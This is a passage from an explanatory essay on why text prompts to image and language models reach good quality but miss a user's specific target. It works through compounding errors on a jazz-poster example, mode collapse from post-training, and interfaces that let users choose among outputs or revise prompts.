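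The researchers made these omissions themselves, so the percentages measure what happens when a requirement is missing, not how often people forget one. Counting real omissions would be much harder, because someone would have to know what each writer wanted but didn't write.

#### Lacking the words

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), a controlled study of 120 beginners, students saw the wording of their prompts as a main reason for failure. Lucchetti and colleagues tested this by swapping technical terms in the students' prompts and having two sizes of Llama 3.1 write the programs again. Replacing loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results, but replacing standard terms with loose ones sometimes made them worse, especially when the loose term had its own technical meaning. For example, "set" is a poor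 substitute for "list" because Python has both and they behave differently.

Wording therefore seems to matter less for simple programs than the students thought, and less than the instruction gap would suggest. But the test could only swap words that were already there. A student who couldn't think how to describe rounding might have left it out, and the analysis would have counted that as missing information. Programs are also a favourable case, because a few plain sentences can completely specify a grocery bill. It is much less clear that any number of sentences could fully specify the illustrator's scowl.

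#### Not having decided

Sometimes users don't yet have a preference to express. Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for those that people work out when they have to choose, instead of recalling them from memory. The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, they should have set the higher price on the bet they chose.

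Design is similar, according to the research that Subramonyam and colleagues review. A commission is typically an *ill-defined problem*, meaning that it leaves out much of what the designer needs to know to solve it, and designers develop their idea of a good solution as they work. In one study, art students set up and drew a still life. Those who handled the objects, rearranged them and looked from different angles made drawings that experts judged more original and of higher quality, and they had gained more professional recognition years later. The capable artists in this study spent time finding out what to draw before drawing it, but this doesn't prove that exploring improved their drawings, because better artists may simply explore more.

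With a prompt box, users have to supply the result of that process at the start. In the notation used for measuring steerability, the illustrator's reward function r(x) doesn't yet have settled values for two pictures that differ only in the slippers. If asked about the slippers, the illustrator may give an answer, but it may be invented on the spot and could change after the illustrator sees a picture.

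### What practice cures

Prompting is to some extent a skill that people can learn. *AtelierEval* found that some people are consistently better than others at putting a picture into words, and experienced users can learn which details a model tends to get wrong.

For *The Prompt Artists*, Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) surveyed 161 people at a US technology company who used its internal image generators, and interviewed 11 prolific users, who had each made thousands of images. The interviewees worked hard to find the right words. One read architecture blogs for vocabulary and another used a thesaurus. One preferred "intricate" to "detailed" because common words tended to give dull pictures. Another learned by trial and error to write "mature tree" for a large tree.

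This is good evidence that practice helps people who lack the words, but weaker evidence that it helps them get a specific result, because these artists valued originality highly and could count a surprise as a success. One of them, Dan Smith, often placed animals in tall grass because the models drew paws badly. This workaround can produce an attractive picture, but it wouldn't satisfy a client who had asked to see the paws. Irina Blok, a designer with years of experience, accepted not having full control and found "beauty in this".

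Still, 63% of survey respondents wanted more control, such as the ability to assign a value to each word in the prompt, and 75% wanted to rework existing images, especially to adjust where things were. Most respondents were using the models out of curiosity, so these figures describe interested employees more than experts. Image tools have since added many such controls.

Practice seems to help less with details that people take for granted. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that companies and developers had published, and the models met 65.2% of those without being told. Practised writers were apparently specifying many things the model would have done anyway. The researchers also took a website-building prompt shared by users of the coding tool Cursor and had software choose which requirements to keep. This cut the prompt from 431 tokens to 121, and the resulting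 websites met 47% of the full list of requirements, up from 44%.

Users' knowledge of a model's habits can also go out of date. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had learned to leave that instruction out would have needed to add it, and would probably have found this out from a complaint.

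## Why prompts reach good quality but miss specific targets

Even an experienced user leaves some details out of a prompt, and the model gets some of the others wrong. Each loss may be small, but they compound.

### The odds on a poster

Suppose a client wants a poster for a jazz festival and has twelve details in mind: the main subject, its pose, its place in the frame, the setting, the time of day, the viewpoint, the drawing style, the palette, the lettering, the position of the title, the border and the mood. Each detail has four options, only one of which the client would accept. For example, the setting could be a club, a street, a rooftop or a riverbank, and the client wants the rooftop.

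If the client asks only for a good poster for a jazz festival and the model picks every option at random, the chance of getting the right combination is 1 in 4¹², or about 1 in 16.8 million. Most of the other combinations might still make good posters, so the client is likely to get a good poster that isn't the one they wanted.

Now suppose the client states eight of the details and leaves out the pose, the viewpoint, the lettering and the border. The model follows each stated detail 90% of the time and still guesses the other four. The chance of a match is

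0.9⁸ × (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.43 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.17%. This is some 28,000 times better than before, but it still means one success in about 600 tries.

Multiplying the chances assumes that getting one detail right has no bearing on the others. In real posters, though, a 1920s drawing style tends to come with 1920s lettering and a matching border. If the four unstated details always came together in one of four matching sets, the client would face one open choice instead of four, and the chance would rise to 0.43 ÷ 4, or about 11%. This helps only clients whose wishes fit the pattern, and someone who wants a 1920s drawing with graffiti lettering could do worse than with random choices.

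The calculation also assumes that the model picks evenly among the options, but in practice it picks some more often than others. Suppose that for each unstated detail it picks one option 80% of the time and splits the remaining 20% evenly among the other three. With the same model and equally detailed prompts, a client who wants the most common option for all four details succeeds about 18% of the time, while a client who wants a less common option for all four succeeds about once in 118,000 tries.

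### Where the defaults come from

After a model's initial training on existing work, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses, then use *preference training* to adjust it toward outputs that people prefer.

In a typical version, people see two outputs for the same prompt and vote for the better one. The developers use the votes to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any output a score. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, says that people will prefer output A to output B with probability

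1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))),

where s is the score. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of votes. The developers then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher. Unlike the reward function r(x) of a single user, s combines the tastes of everyone who voted.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from competing image generators without knowing which generator made which. No voter has seen the jazz client's brief, so a model can learn from the votes what people tend to like in a poster, but not which border this client wants.

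Preference training can also make outputs less varied. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes this partly to scoring each picture separately. Ten different posters then score no higher in total than ten near-copies of the highest-scoring one, so the generator gradually shifts toward producing near-copies. The paper describes image generators that ended up producing almost the same face from almost the same angle.

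The votes themselves may favour conventional text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term *typicality bias* for people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct and measured how typical each response was, using two language models that had not yet had preference training. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may reflect real quality.

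Even a mild bias of this kind can have a large effect. *Verbalized Sampling* writes the score as

s(x) = q(x) + α · log p₀(x | c),

where q is the output's real quality, p₀ is the model's distribution before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one of the two models and 0.65 with the other. If β is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, the best-scoring distribution is proportional to

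p₀(x | c)^γ · e^(q(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several outputs are equally good, the quality term cancels out, and their relative probabilities after training depend only on their starting probabilities raised to the power γ. If three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 5, training changes those probabilities to about 92%, 7% and 1%. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

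Fine-tuning on example responses also reduces the variety of a model's outputs, and may do so more than preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. In the version that reasons before it answers, fine-tuning on example responses removed 62% of the original variety in meaning, and preference training removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. The reasoning version had learned from responses by two other models, which probably explains much of its early loss.

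Their results for short stories nearly explain why prompts reach good quality but miss specific targets. The researchers had each model write 16 stories per prompt, which amounted to an estimated 6.9 distinct stories before the extra training and about 2.6 after it. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The training had made the models much more likely to write a good story but much less likely to write an unusual one.

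Less variety is not always a loss. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs on one set of programming problems, just 38% of the drop in variety remained. The rest came from the models making fewer kinds of mistake. On an instruction-following test, however, 83% of the drop remained.

### How narrow the defaults are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the answers of more than 70 language models are. They had each model answer 100 real, open-ended user requests 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers get 1 and unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of the sets of 50, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both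 returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores look more alarming than they should. Unrelated answers are a weak comparison because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but a smaller one.

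Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might choose a river too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but gave up on them because they suspected most were AI-written.

Defaults differ from model to model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma keeps naming characters Elara, while other models favour Elias. It cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's fondness for Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt calls for an even choice among several options, models pick the same option in more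 than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some tasks, so training often narrows output, though not always.

The 80% favourite in the poster example therefore looks realistic for the jazz client, and it may be too low for some details. A client who states the unusual detail can often, but not always, overcome the default.

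### When the default overrides the request

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper about artists who want something other than conventional beauty, tested image generators with prompts for deliberately unattractive effects such as poor lighting or clashing colours. It also tested the reward models that developers use in preference training. Each reward model scored two pictures against an unconventional prompt, one made from that prompt and one from an ordinary version of it. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt only 38% of the time, evidently because it favoured the prettier picture. CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches a text, scored the fitting picture higher 91% of the time.

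A generator trained on such scores can have trouble producing angry faces. Guo and colleagues put happy, sad, fearful and angry faces into otherwise neutral scenes and had a program score how well each face showed the requested emotion. Flux Dev, an image generator from 2024, scored 0.50 for happy faces and 0.51 for angry ones. DanceFlux, a version trained further toward general taste, scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones.

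The fault can also appear in style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture that came out oily and overworked although the prompt asked for minimalism. A person scored it low, but the reward model scored it high. Ban and colleagues asked for the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish picture-book artist, and their trained model drifted toward photorealism, while the original model kept to the style.

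Developers can correct much of this. Ban and colleagues found that votes mostly reward overall looks and carry little information about whether a requested object is missing. They had a language model break each training prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a particular object, and rewarded the image model for pictures that met these requirements. When this was the only reward, the image model added things that contradicted the prompt. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the model added a solid wooden horse, presumably because it made the toys easier to recognise.

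They therefore added a penalty for unwanted extras. With this penalty and some further safeguards, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 66% of the time, compared with only 51% after training on votes alone. Guo and colleagues also tested Google's Nano Banana, which scored 0.84 for angry faces, so a model that produces attractive pictures by default can still draw an angry face when asked.

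### Other errors on stated details

Some errors are objective mismatches with the prompt. A model may draw five musicians instead of four, put the saxophonist on the wrong side of the stage, or attach an attribute to the wrong object, such as making the piano blue when the prompt asks for a red piano and a blue curtain.

*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how often such errors occurred in slightly older models. The paper uses a test with 1,060 prompts and 8,182 yes-or-no questions about what the prompts asked for. Flux Dev's pictures passed 79.1% of the questions. The rate was 89.1% for one set of descriptive paragraphs, 73.3% for descriptions of body poses and 56.7% for prompts from Midjourney users.

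If the errors were independent, a model that passed 79.1% of questions would get all eight right on only about 15% of prompts. The true share is probably higher, because one mistake can cause the model to fail several questions. If the piano is missing, for example, the model also fails the questions about its colour and position.

Current generators do much better on simple requests, as their GenEval scores show, but even the best still fail on the far harder prompts that Hu and colleagues wrote. Generators should now be fairly reliable for a poster with one saxophonist on a rooftop, but not for one with 23 musicians in a specified seating plan.

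Adding instructions can also make a model less reliable on each one, as Yang and colleagues found with developers' prompts, and these losses compound. If a model followed each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time, as it does when given only one, and its errors were independent, it would satisfy all 19 about 78% of the time. At GPT-4o's actual rate of 85.0%, it would do so less than 5% of the time. A user who lengthens the prompt after every disappointing result may therefore cause the model to miss requirements it previously met.

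Errors of this kind also contribute to the prompt-output misalignment that Vafa and colleagues measured.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

Better models may well eliminate errors on stated details, but that would not solve the whole problem. The table shows how the jazz client would fare without those errors, again assuming independent details and four equally likely options for anything unstated.

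| Details the client states | Model follows each 90% of the time | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 0.17% | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| All 12 | 28% | 89% | 100% |

When the prompt states eight details, even a model that draws all eight correctly succeeds only once in 256 tries, because the prompt leaves the pose, viewpoint, lettering and border to chance. Stating those four details as well raises the existing, imperfect model's chance of success to 28%. Once the prompt includes every detail, the model's accuracy matters a great deal.

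The shortfall therefore has two parts. *Missing capability* means the prompt contains the detail but the model fails to carry it out, which better training can fix. *Missing information* means the prompt doesn't contain the detail, so the model can only guess it or get it from another source.

Better models can make better guesses. If a request mentions a 1920s theme, a knowledgeable model will choose lettering to suit. If it can see that the client's last ten posters all have plain borders, a plain border is a reasonable guess. But the available evidence limits how accurate these guesses can be. When four options are equally likely given all the evidence the model has, no model can be right more than 25% of the time on average. The same limit applies to software that expands a short prompt, without showing the user, before the image generator receives it.

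*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) built this separation into an experiment. The researchers started with a very detailed description of a picture, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a natural request. An assistant then had to recover the missing details, and it could ask questions to do so. Training improved its results, which the researchers attribute to better interaction rather than better guessing. In one of their examples, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast but doesn't mention that it's for a furniture catalogue. The wood of the table hardly matters in most such pictures, but it matters a lot in a catalogue.

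A model also has to infer whether an unstated detail matters to the user. Ban and colleagues' penalty for extras would be wrong for a prompt such as a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding some flowers is a fair artistic choice. They had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the penalty only to the strict ones. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, their labels matched the model's 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. So prompts carry useful clues about how much freedom the user is offering. But the researchers had already removed underspecified one-line prompts, which have the fewest clues, from the training set.

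Guessing well can even require narrow defaults. Suppose 40% of clients who don't specify the lettering want art deco, 30% want brush script, 20% want block capitals and 10% want something handwritten. A model that always supplies art deco satisfies 40% of them on the first try. A model that supplies each style as often as clients want it satisfies only 30%, because it often gives brush script to someone who wanted art deco. If each client sees one poster, the model that always supplies art deco is better. But the other 60% of clients can't get the lettering they want by generating the poster again, because the model will give them art deco every time.

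## Choosing among several outputs

When each client sees only one poster, always using art deco lettering works best, satisfying 40% of clients. Showing each client four art deco posters still satisfies only 40%. If the model varies the lettering in proportion to how many clients want each style, about 73% will find at least one poster with the lettering they had in mind. If it makes one poster in each of the four styles, every client will find one.

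### What extra samples buy

If a single output has probability p of being acceptable, and the model draws N outputs independently, the chance that at least one is acceptable is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N of them miss. For a client who wants block capitals and doesn't mind about anything else, p is 0.2 with the varied model, and four posters give a 59% chance of success. A client with several unstated details in mind might have a p of 0.001. Four posters then give a 0.4% chance, and it would take 693 to reach an even chance. Generating a few extra outputs helps a lot when the target is broad and hardly at all when it is narrow.

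An average value of p can make generating several outputs look more effective than it is. Suppose p is 0.4 for half the clients and zero for the rest, because the model never produces what they want. The average is 0.2, but four posters per client satisfy only 44% of clients, and no number of posters will satisfy more than half. Users whose wishes go against a model's strong default are in much the same position as the second group.

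### How much information a choice carries

Choosing one output from N has only N possible results, so it can convey at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one poster from four conveys at most two bits. The jazz poster has twelve details with four options each, so specifying all of them takes 24 bits. A client who asked only for "a good poster for a jazz festival" would need at least twelve rounds of choosing, and twelve would be enough only if every round split the remaining possibilities into four equal groups. Showing eight posters at a time instead of four would add only one bit per round.

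Most choices convey less than the maximum. If the four posters are nearly identical, the client picks more or less at random, and the choice conveys almost nothing about what they want. If 85% of clients would pick the same poster and the rest would split evenly among the other three, the choice conveys about 0.85 bits on average. A model with narrow defaults therefore makes the right poster less likely to be among the options and each choice less informative.

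Some systems gather more information in each round by letting users mark as many outputs as they like. Nine pictures, each marked or left unmarked, allow 512 different answers, or up to nine bits. But the marks can be hard to interpret. A user who marks a poster of a rooftop band may have liked the rooftop, the lettering or the colours. Showing posters that differ in only one detail avoids this confusion, but it amounts to a multiple-choice question with pictures as the answers.

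### Choosing over several rounds

Since one choice conveys so little, many systems ask for a series of choices. The system shows some variations, the user picks the closest, and the system bases its next variations on that one. The user only has to recognise which option is better and never has to describe anything.

The main difficulty is deciding how much to change in each variation. If the changes are too small, the options look alike and progress is slow, but if they are too large, the next round may lose what the user liked about the last one.

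Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, built a system that let users refine a picture by choosing among variations. Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and similar embeddings give similar pictures. To make the variations, the system moved the current embedding a short way towards those of several random strings of characters, which it selected to be as different from one another as possible. It then moved each result slightly back towards the original prompt to keep the pictures on the same subject. The user chose one of five variations and set how far to move towards it.

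Eight people tried the system for 20 rounds and also spent 20 rounds rewriting prompts. Six preferred the picture they had reached by choosing, and they found choosing less tedious. The method suited people who had no clear picture in mind. Those who had written prompts first tended to have a definite target by the time they used the system, and they depended on it happening to suggest something closer to that target. Eight people are too few to measure this difference, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

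### Learning from every choice

The basic loop keeps only the user's latest choice, while *preferential Bayesian optimisation*, a method that predates today's image generators, uses every choice the user has made. It assumes the user has a hidden score f(x) for every design x, and prefers x to y when f(x) is greater than f(y). A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the user's comparisons to estimate the score of every possible design and the uncertainty of each estimate. The model assumes that similar designs have similar scores, so each comparison also provides evidence about designs the user hasn't seen. The system next shows designs whose estimated score is high, or uncertain enough that they might turn out to be better.

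Yuki Koyama and colleagues built two well-known interfaces on this principle. In the first, from 2017, the user moved one slider that changed several properties of an image, and the system used the result to work out the next slider. The second, from 2020, replaced the slider with a gallery from which the user picked the best picture. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) lists photography, typography and data visualisation among the uses of such methods. These methods work well for a task like adjusting a photograph, where a few numbers for brightness, contrast and colour cover most of what the user might want. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) points out that the statistical models often perform poorly when there are many more dimensions. A prompt can vary in so many ways that nobody could list them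 as a set of sliders.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, made the problem manageable by searching a fixed pool of prompts. Their method, APOHF, has a language model write the pool from the user's first prompt or a few examples of the task. In each round, the user sees outputs from two of the prompts and picks the better one. A small neural network learns from these choices to predict a score h(x) for each prompt x. It is trained with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but on one person's choices.

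The first prompt in each pair is the one with the highest predicted score. The second is the one with the highest value of

h(x) + ν · u(x),

where u(x) measures the uncertainty about x and ν sets how much that uncertainty counts. The uncertainty is greatest for prompts unlike the first one and unlike those the user has already compared. Each pair therefore sets the current favourite against a promising alternative. Results got worse when Lin and colleagues set ν to zero, and also when they picked the pairs at random.

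These tests used a program in place of human users. It chose between instructions by how accurately a language model performed a task with each, or between pictures by how closely each resembled a target. The target picture came from a prompt in the pool, so the search could always succeed in principle, but real users have no guarantee that the pool contains a suitable prompt.

Some of the searches were also very long. When a language model had to name the larger of two animals, the best instruction APOHF had found scored 0.30 at the start, 0.55 after 60 comparisons and a perfect 1.00 after 120. On another task, finding opposites of words, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.70 in only ten comparisons. A company might well pay someone to make 120 comparisons for an instruction it will use thousands of times, but hardly anyone would make that many for one poster.

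### Writing new prompts from the choices

Li and colleagues dropped the fixed pool in their system, APPO. The user types a short prompt naming the main objects, and a language model expands it into nine prompts in very different styles. The user sees one picture from each prompt and marks the pictures they like, without seeing the prompts.

If the user marks three, the system carries those three prompts over to the next round. It writes three more by altering rejected prompts to be more like the chosen ones, guided by a summary of what the user has liked and disliked. It makes the last three by combining features of the chosen prompts and then changing some of them. If the altered prompts are very similar to the chosen ones, the system makes bigger changes to this last group so that the gallery doesn't become uniform too early. A separate check restores any object from the user's original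 prompt that has dropped out.

Sixteen people used APPO and three other tools with Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023. With each tool, they tried to match a target picture and then to make a picture of their own idea. On average, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds with APPO and more than six with PromptCharm, an interface that helps users edit their prompts. They found APPO less mentally demanding than the other three tools, but generally felt less able to express themselves with it. Participants decided for themselves when a picture was good enough, even when they had a target to match, so the number of rounds doesn't measure how close they came to it.

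APPO did much worse in a later experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*. Fifteen people each tried to match ten detailed pictures, starting from a prompt that named only the subject. They took 13.9 rounds on average with APPO, close to the limit of 15, and 11.2 with the researchers' own system, HRFD. Both figures are much higher than in the first study, probably because the pictures had so much detail and the starting prompts left out nearly all of it.

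HRFD relies on counting where APPO relies on a language model's interpretation. A vision model labels each picture with features from a fixed list, such as its style, composition and brightness, and the system compares how often each feature appears among liked and disliked pictures. Suppose the jazz client likes three posters out of nine. Two of the three have a plain border, as does one of the six rejected posters. The odds ratio for plain borders is then (2 × 5) ÷ (1 × 1) = 10, which suggests that the client likes them. (The real system starts every count at one, so that it never divides by zero.)

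HRFD keeps a separate count for each feature, so users can pick one picture for its composition and another for its lighting. Participants often wanted to do this, but Wang and colleagues report that such choices gave APPO contradictory signals. However, HRFD can't learn a preference for any feature that isn't on its list.

The experiment also compared a series of choices with a single one. In a third condition, a language model rewrote the prompt without feedback, and participants picked the best match from one pool with as many pictures as the longest HRFD session. Their picks averaged 0.79 in CLIP similarity to the target, against 0.83 with APPO and 0.86 with HRFD. Choosing repeatedly gave better results than choosing once from a pool at least as large. However, the participants had some training and were told not to change their minds partway through, which ordinary users might find difficult.

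### The image-steering experiment

Vafa and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison between choosing pictures and rewriting prompts. They recruited 500 people for a reproduction task on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model whose published weights let the researchers alter the starting noise. One group had five attempts at writing a prompt. The others wrote one prompt, which they couldn't change afterward, and then had four rounds of choosing. In each round, they saw two variations of their current picture and could pick one or keep the picture they had.

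The system made each variation by mixing the current picture's noise, z, with fresh noise, ε:

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] ÷ √[(1 − s)² + s²].

Here s is the step size, and the division keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. When s is 0.1, the new noise is almost the same as the old, but when s is 1, none of the old noise remains, so the variation is a fresh run of the same prompt.

One version of the system used random variations and no training. The other had learned which step size to use in each round from 60,000 simulated sessions, in which a program played the user and always chose the picture closest to the target, as measured by DreamSim. The system tried ten step sizes and came to favour those that led to the most improvement. It had no access to the target when real people used it.

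Some targets were ordinary images made from captions, as in the earlier study. Others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first was, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity.

| Method | Ordinary images: closer | Ordinary images: gain | Tile patterns: closer | Tile patterns: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
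| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, random suggestions | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, learned suggestions | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

This is a good result for so little input. Each round offered three options, counting the option to stay, so each choice conveyed at most 1.6 bits and all four conveyed at most about 6.3 bits.

Vafa and colleagues describe the learned version as more than a twofold improvement over text. This compares the gains from the first picture to the last, such as 0.053 against 0.025 for ordinary images, not how close the final pictures were to their targets. In their earlier study of ten mostly newer models, people who rewrote prompts raised average similarity from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. That gain of 0.056 is about the same as the gain from learned suggestions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison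 is loose because the two studies used different models, but part of the advantage of choosing may reflect how little an old model responded to better prompts.

The scoring also favoured participants who chose between suggestions, because they could keep their current picture if they disliked both. Participants in the text group were scored on their fifth picture even if their third was better. Letting them go back to their best attempt would probably have narrowed the gap.

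DreamSim also complicates the results, because it guided the simulated user's choices and then scored the real participants' pictures. The learned suggestions may therefore have suited DreamSim better than they suited people. This can't explain why random suggestions also beat text, since they involved no training. The evidence that learning the step size helps is weaker. Learned suggestions did better than random ones on all four measures in the table, but only the gain on tile patterns exceeded two standard errors.

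### Where choosing fails

An element missing from the prompt may never appear in any of the outputs. In the APPO study, people failed to get a satisfactory picture in two of 32 trials. In one of these, the person wanted Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name and typed "a big creature that has a long, coiled body" with some remarks about its teeth and eyes. APPO tried several fantasy creatures over ten rounds and never produced the right one. The name alone might have solved the problem in the first round. The image-steering system had a similar weakness, because it changed only the noise, so anything the prompt omitted was left to chance.

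Options can also become too alike. Li and colleagues tested this by removing parts of APPO and using a program to simulate the user. The full system's final pictures were 19.6% more similar to the target than those from simple paraphrases of the first prompt. Without the step that combines and changes the chosen prompts, the gain was only 9.4%, and progress stalled after about six to eight rounds. CLIP was used both to make the simulated choices and to measure the results, so the size of these gains may not carry over to people, but the stalling is consistent with too little variety among the options.

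Too much variety also causes trouble. The other person who failed with APPO found a promising picture early, then kept marking other pictures for features they hoped to add. Those pictures also had features the person didn't want, and the system couldn't identify which features had prompted the choice.

Choosing probably tires people eventually, though the evidence is indirect. Over a few rounds, it seems easier than the alternatives, since participants in the APPO study rated it less effort than editing prompts, writing feedback or answering questions. But a full ten-round session involves looking at 90 pictures. In a study by Wang and colleagues, people making pictures of their own ideas reported a lower workload with HRFD than with APPO. Both methods involved the same clicking, but HRFD needed fewer rounds. It also seems to have interpreted their choices more accurately, which could have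 made the work feel lighter regardless of the number of rounds. Neither study checked whether people chose more carelessly towards the end of a session.

There is even less evidence on whether early options limit the ideas people consider. Subramonyam and colleagues expect users to become attached to the first draft they see, and a gallery could well have the same effect. If all nine initial posters feature a saxophonist, the jazz client may never think to ask for a pianist. The experiments on choosing can't settle this because they mostly gave people a target or asked them to keep their preferences stable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals can shift as they look at pictures, and suggest giving more weight to recent choices. That would help a client who had changed their mind, but not one who had stopped considering alternatives.

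### Letting a program choose

A system can generate a hundred outputs, have a reward model score them, and show the user only the best. This spares the user from looking through them all and can filter out obvious faults, such as a jazz poster whose band has no instruments. But a reward model trained on many people's votes favours what people like in general, so it may discard the one poster a particular client would have chosen.

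Pushing hard for a high score makes the problem worse. Deckers and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a prompt's embedding to raise the resulting picture's score on an aesthetic measure based on 176,000 human ratings. The pictures became more attractive, but after enough adjustments they no longer matched the prompt. The researchers therefore suggest showing users the successive versions and letting them decide when to stop.

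*PrefPO* (2026) has a language model choose according to written criteria instead of general taste. The model compares outputs from two prompts and explains what is wrong with the worse one, and a second model uses the explanation to write a better prompt. The method works only as well as the criteria do, so the user still has to describe what they want. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) leaves the choosing to the user and trains an agent, partly on simulated users, to decide which varied set of pictures to show next based on the user's earlier picks.

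## Revising the prompt after seeing the result

Revising the prompt lets users add information that no set of suggestions contained, such as the name of the serpent Jörmungandr. It also takes more effort than choosing the best of nine pictures.

### What a revision takes

Suppose the jazz client asks for a "lively" poster and gets one that doesn't feel right. The client first has to work out what is wrong, which is difficult without a clear idea of what the poster should have been. The problem might be that the model packed the rooftop with people, when by "lively" the client meant bright colours and a band playing energetically.

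Next the client has to guess the cause. Perhaps the word "lively" produced the crowd, and the client needs a different word. Perhaps the word "festival" did. Or perhaps the model usually leaves the crowd out, and running the same prompt again would be enough. Comparing three or four posters from the same prompt might show which explanation is right, but the people whom Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched improving a chatbot mostly judged each prompt by a single result.

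Finally, the client has to find wording that removes the crowd and leaves everything else unchanged. "No people" might remove the band too.

### Starting again or editing

If the system generates a completely new poster from the revised prompt, it puts even the correct details at risk. Suppose ten details are right and each has a 90% chance of surviving. The chance that all ten survive is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

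Suppose a client has twelve details in mind for a poster, and the current version gets ten of them right. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of surviving a revision, the new poster loses one on average. A client who fixes one fault per round would therefore tend to stay around ten, with different faults each time. If each detail had a 99% chance of surviving, all ten would survive about 90% of the time, and the client would make steady progress. Keeping the same seed helps, but a change of wording can still alter the whole picture.

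The alternative is to edit the existing output by instruction. The client gives the model the poster along with a request such as "make the border plain". The model can then copy the rooftop from the poster and doesn't have to recreate it from a description. Image editors of this kind often redraw the whole frame, though, so they keep the rest of the picture only as well as their training has taught them to. (A mask, which marks the area to change, gives a firmer guarantee.)

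With programs, it is easy to measure what survives a revision, because developers can run the same tests after every change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements built up over eight turns of conversation. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some previously correct behaviour, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept new kinds of input were especially disruptive, since the new code had to fit with all the existing code.

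The damage was uneven, and on a restricted subset of the tasks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept all the tested behaviour in at least half of cases. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break less, but Chang and colleagues still found unrequested changes when they had current models rewrite text. The figures are for code, so they don't show how well today's image editors preserve the parts they should leave alone.

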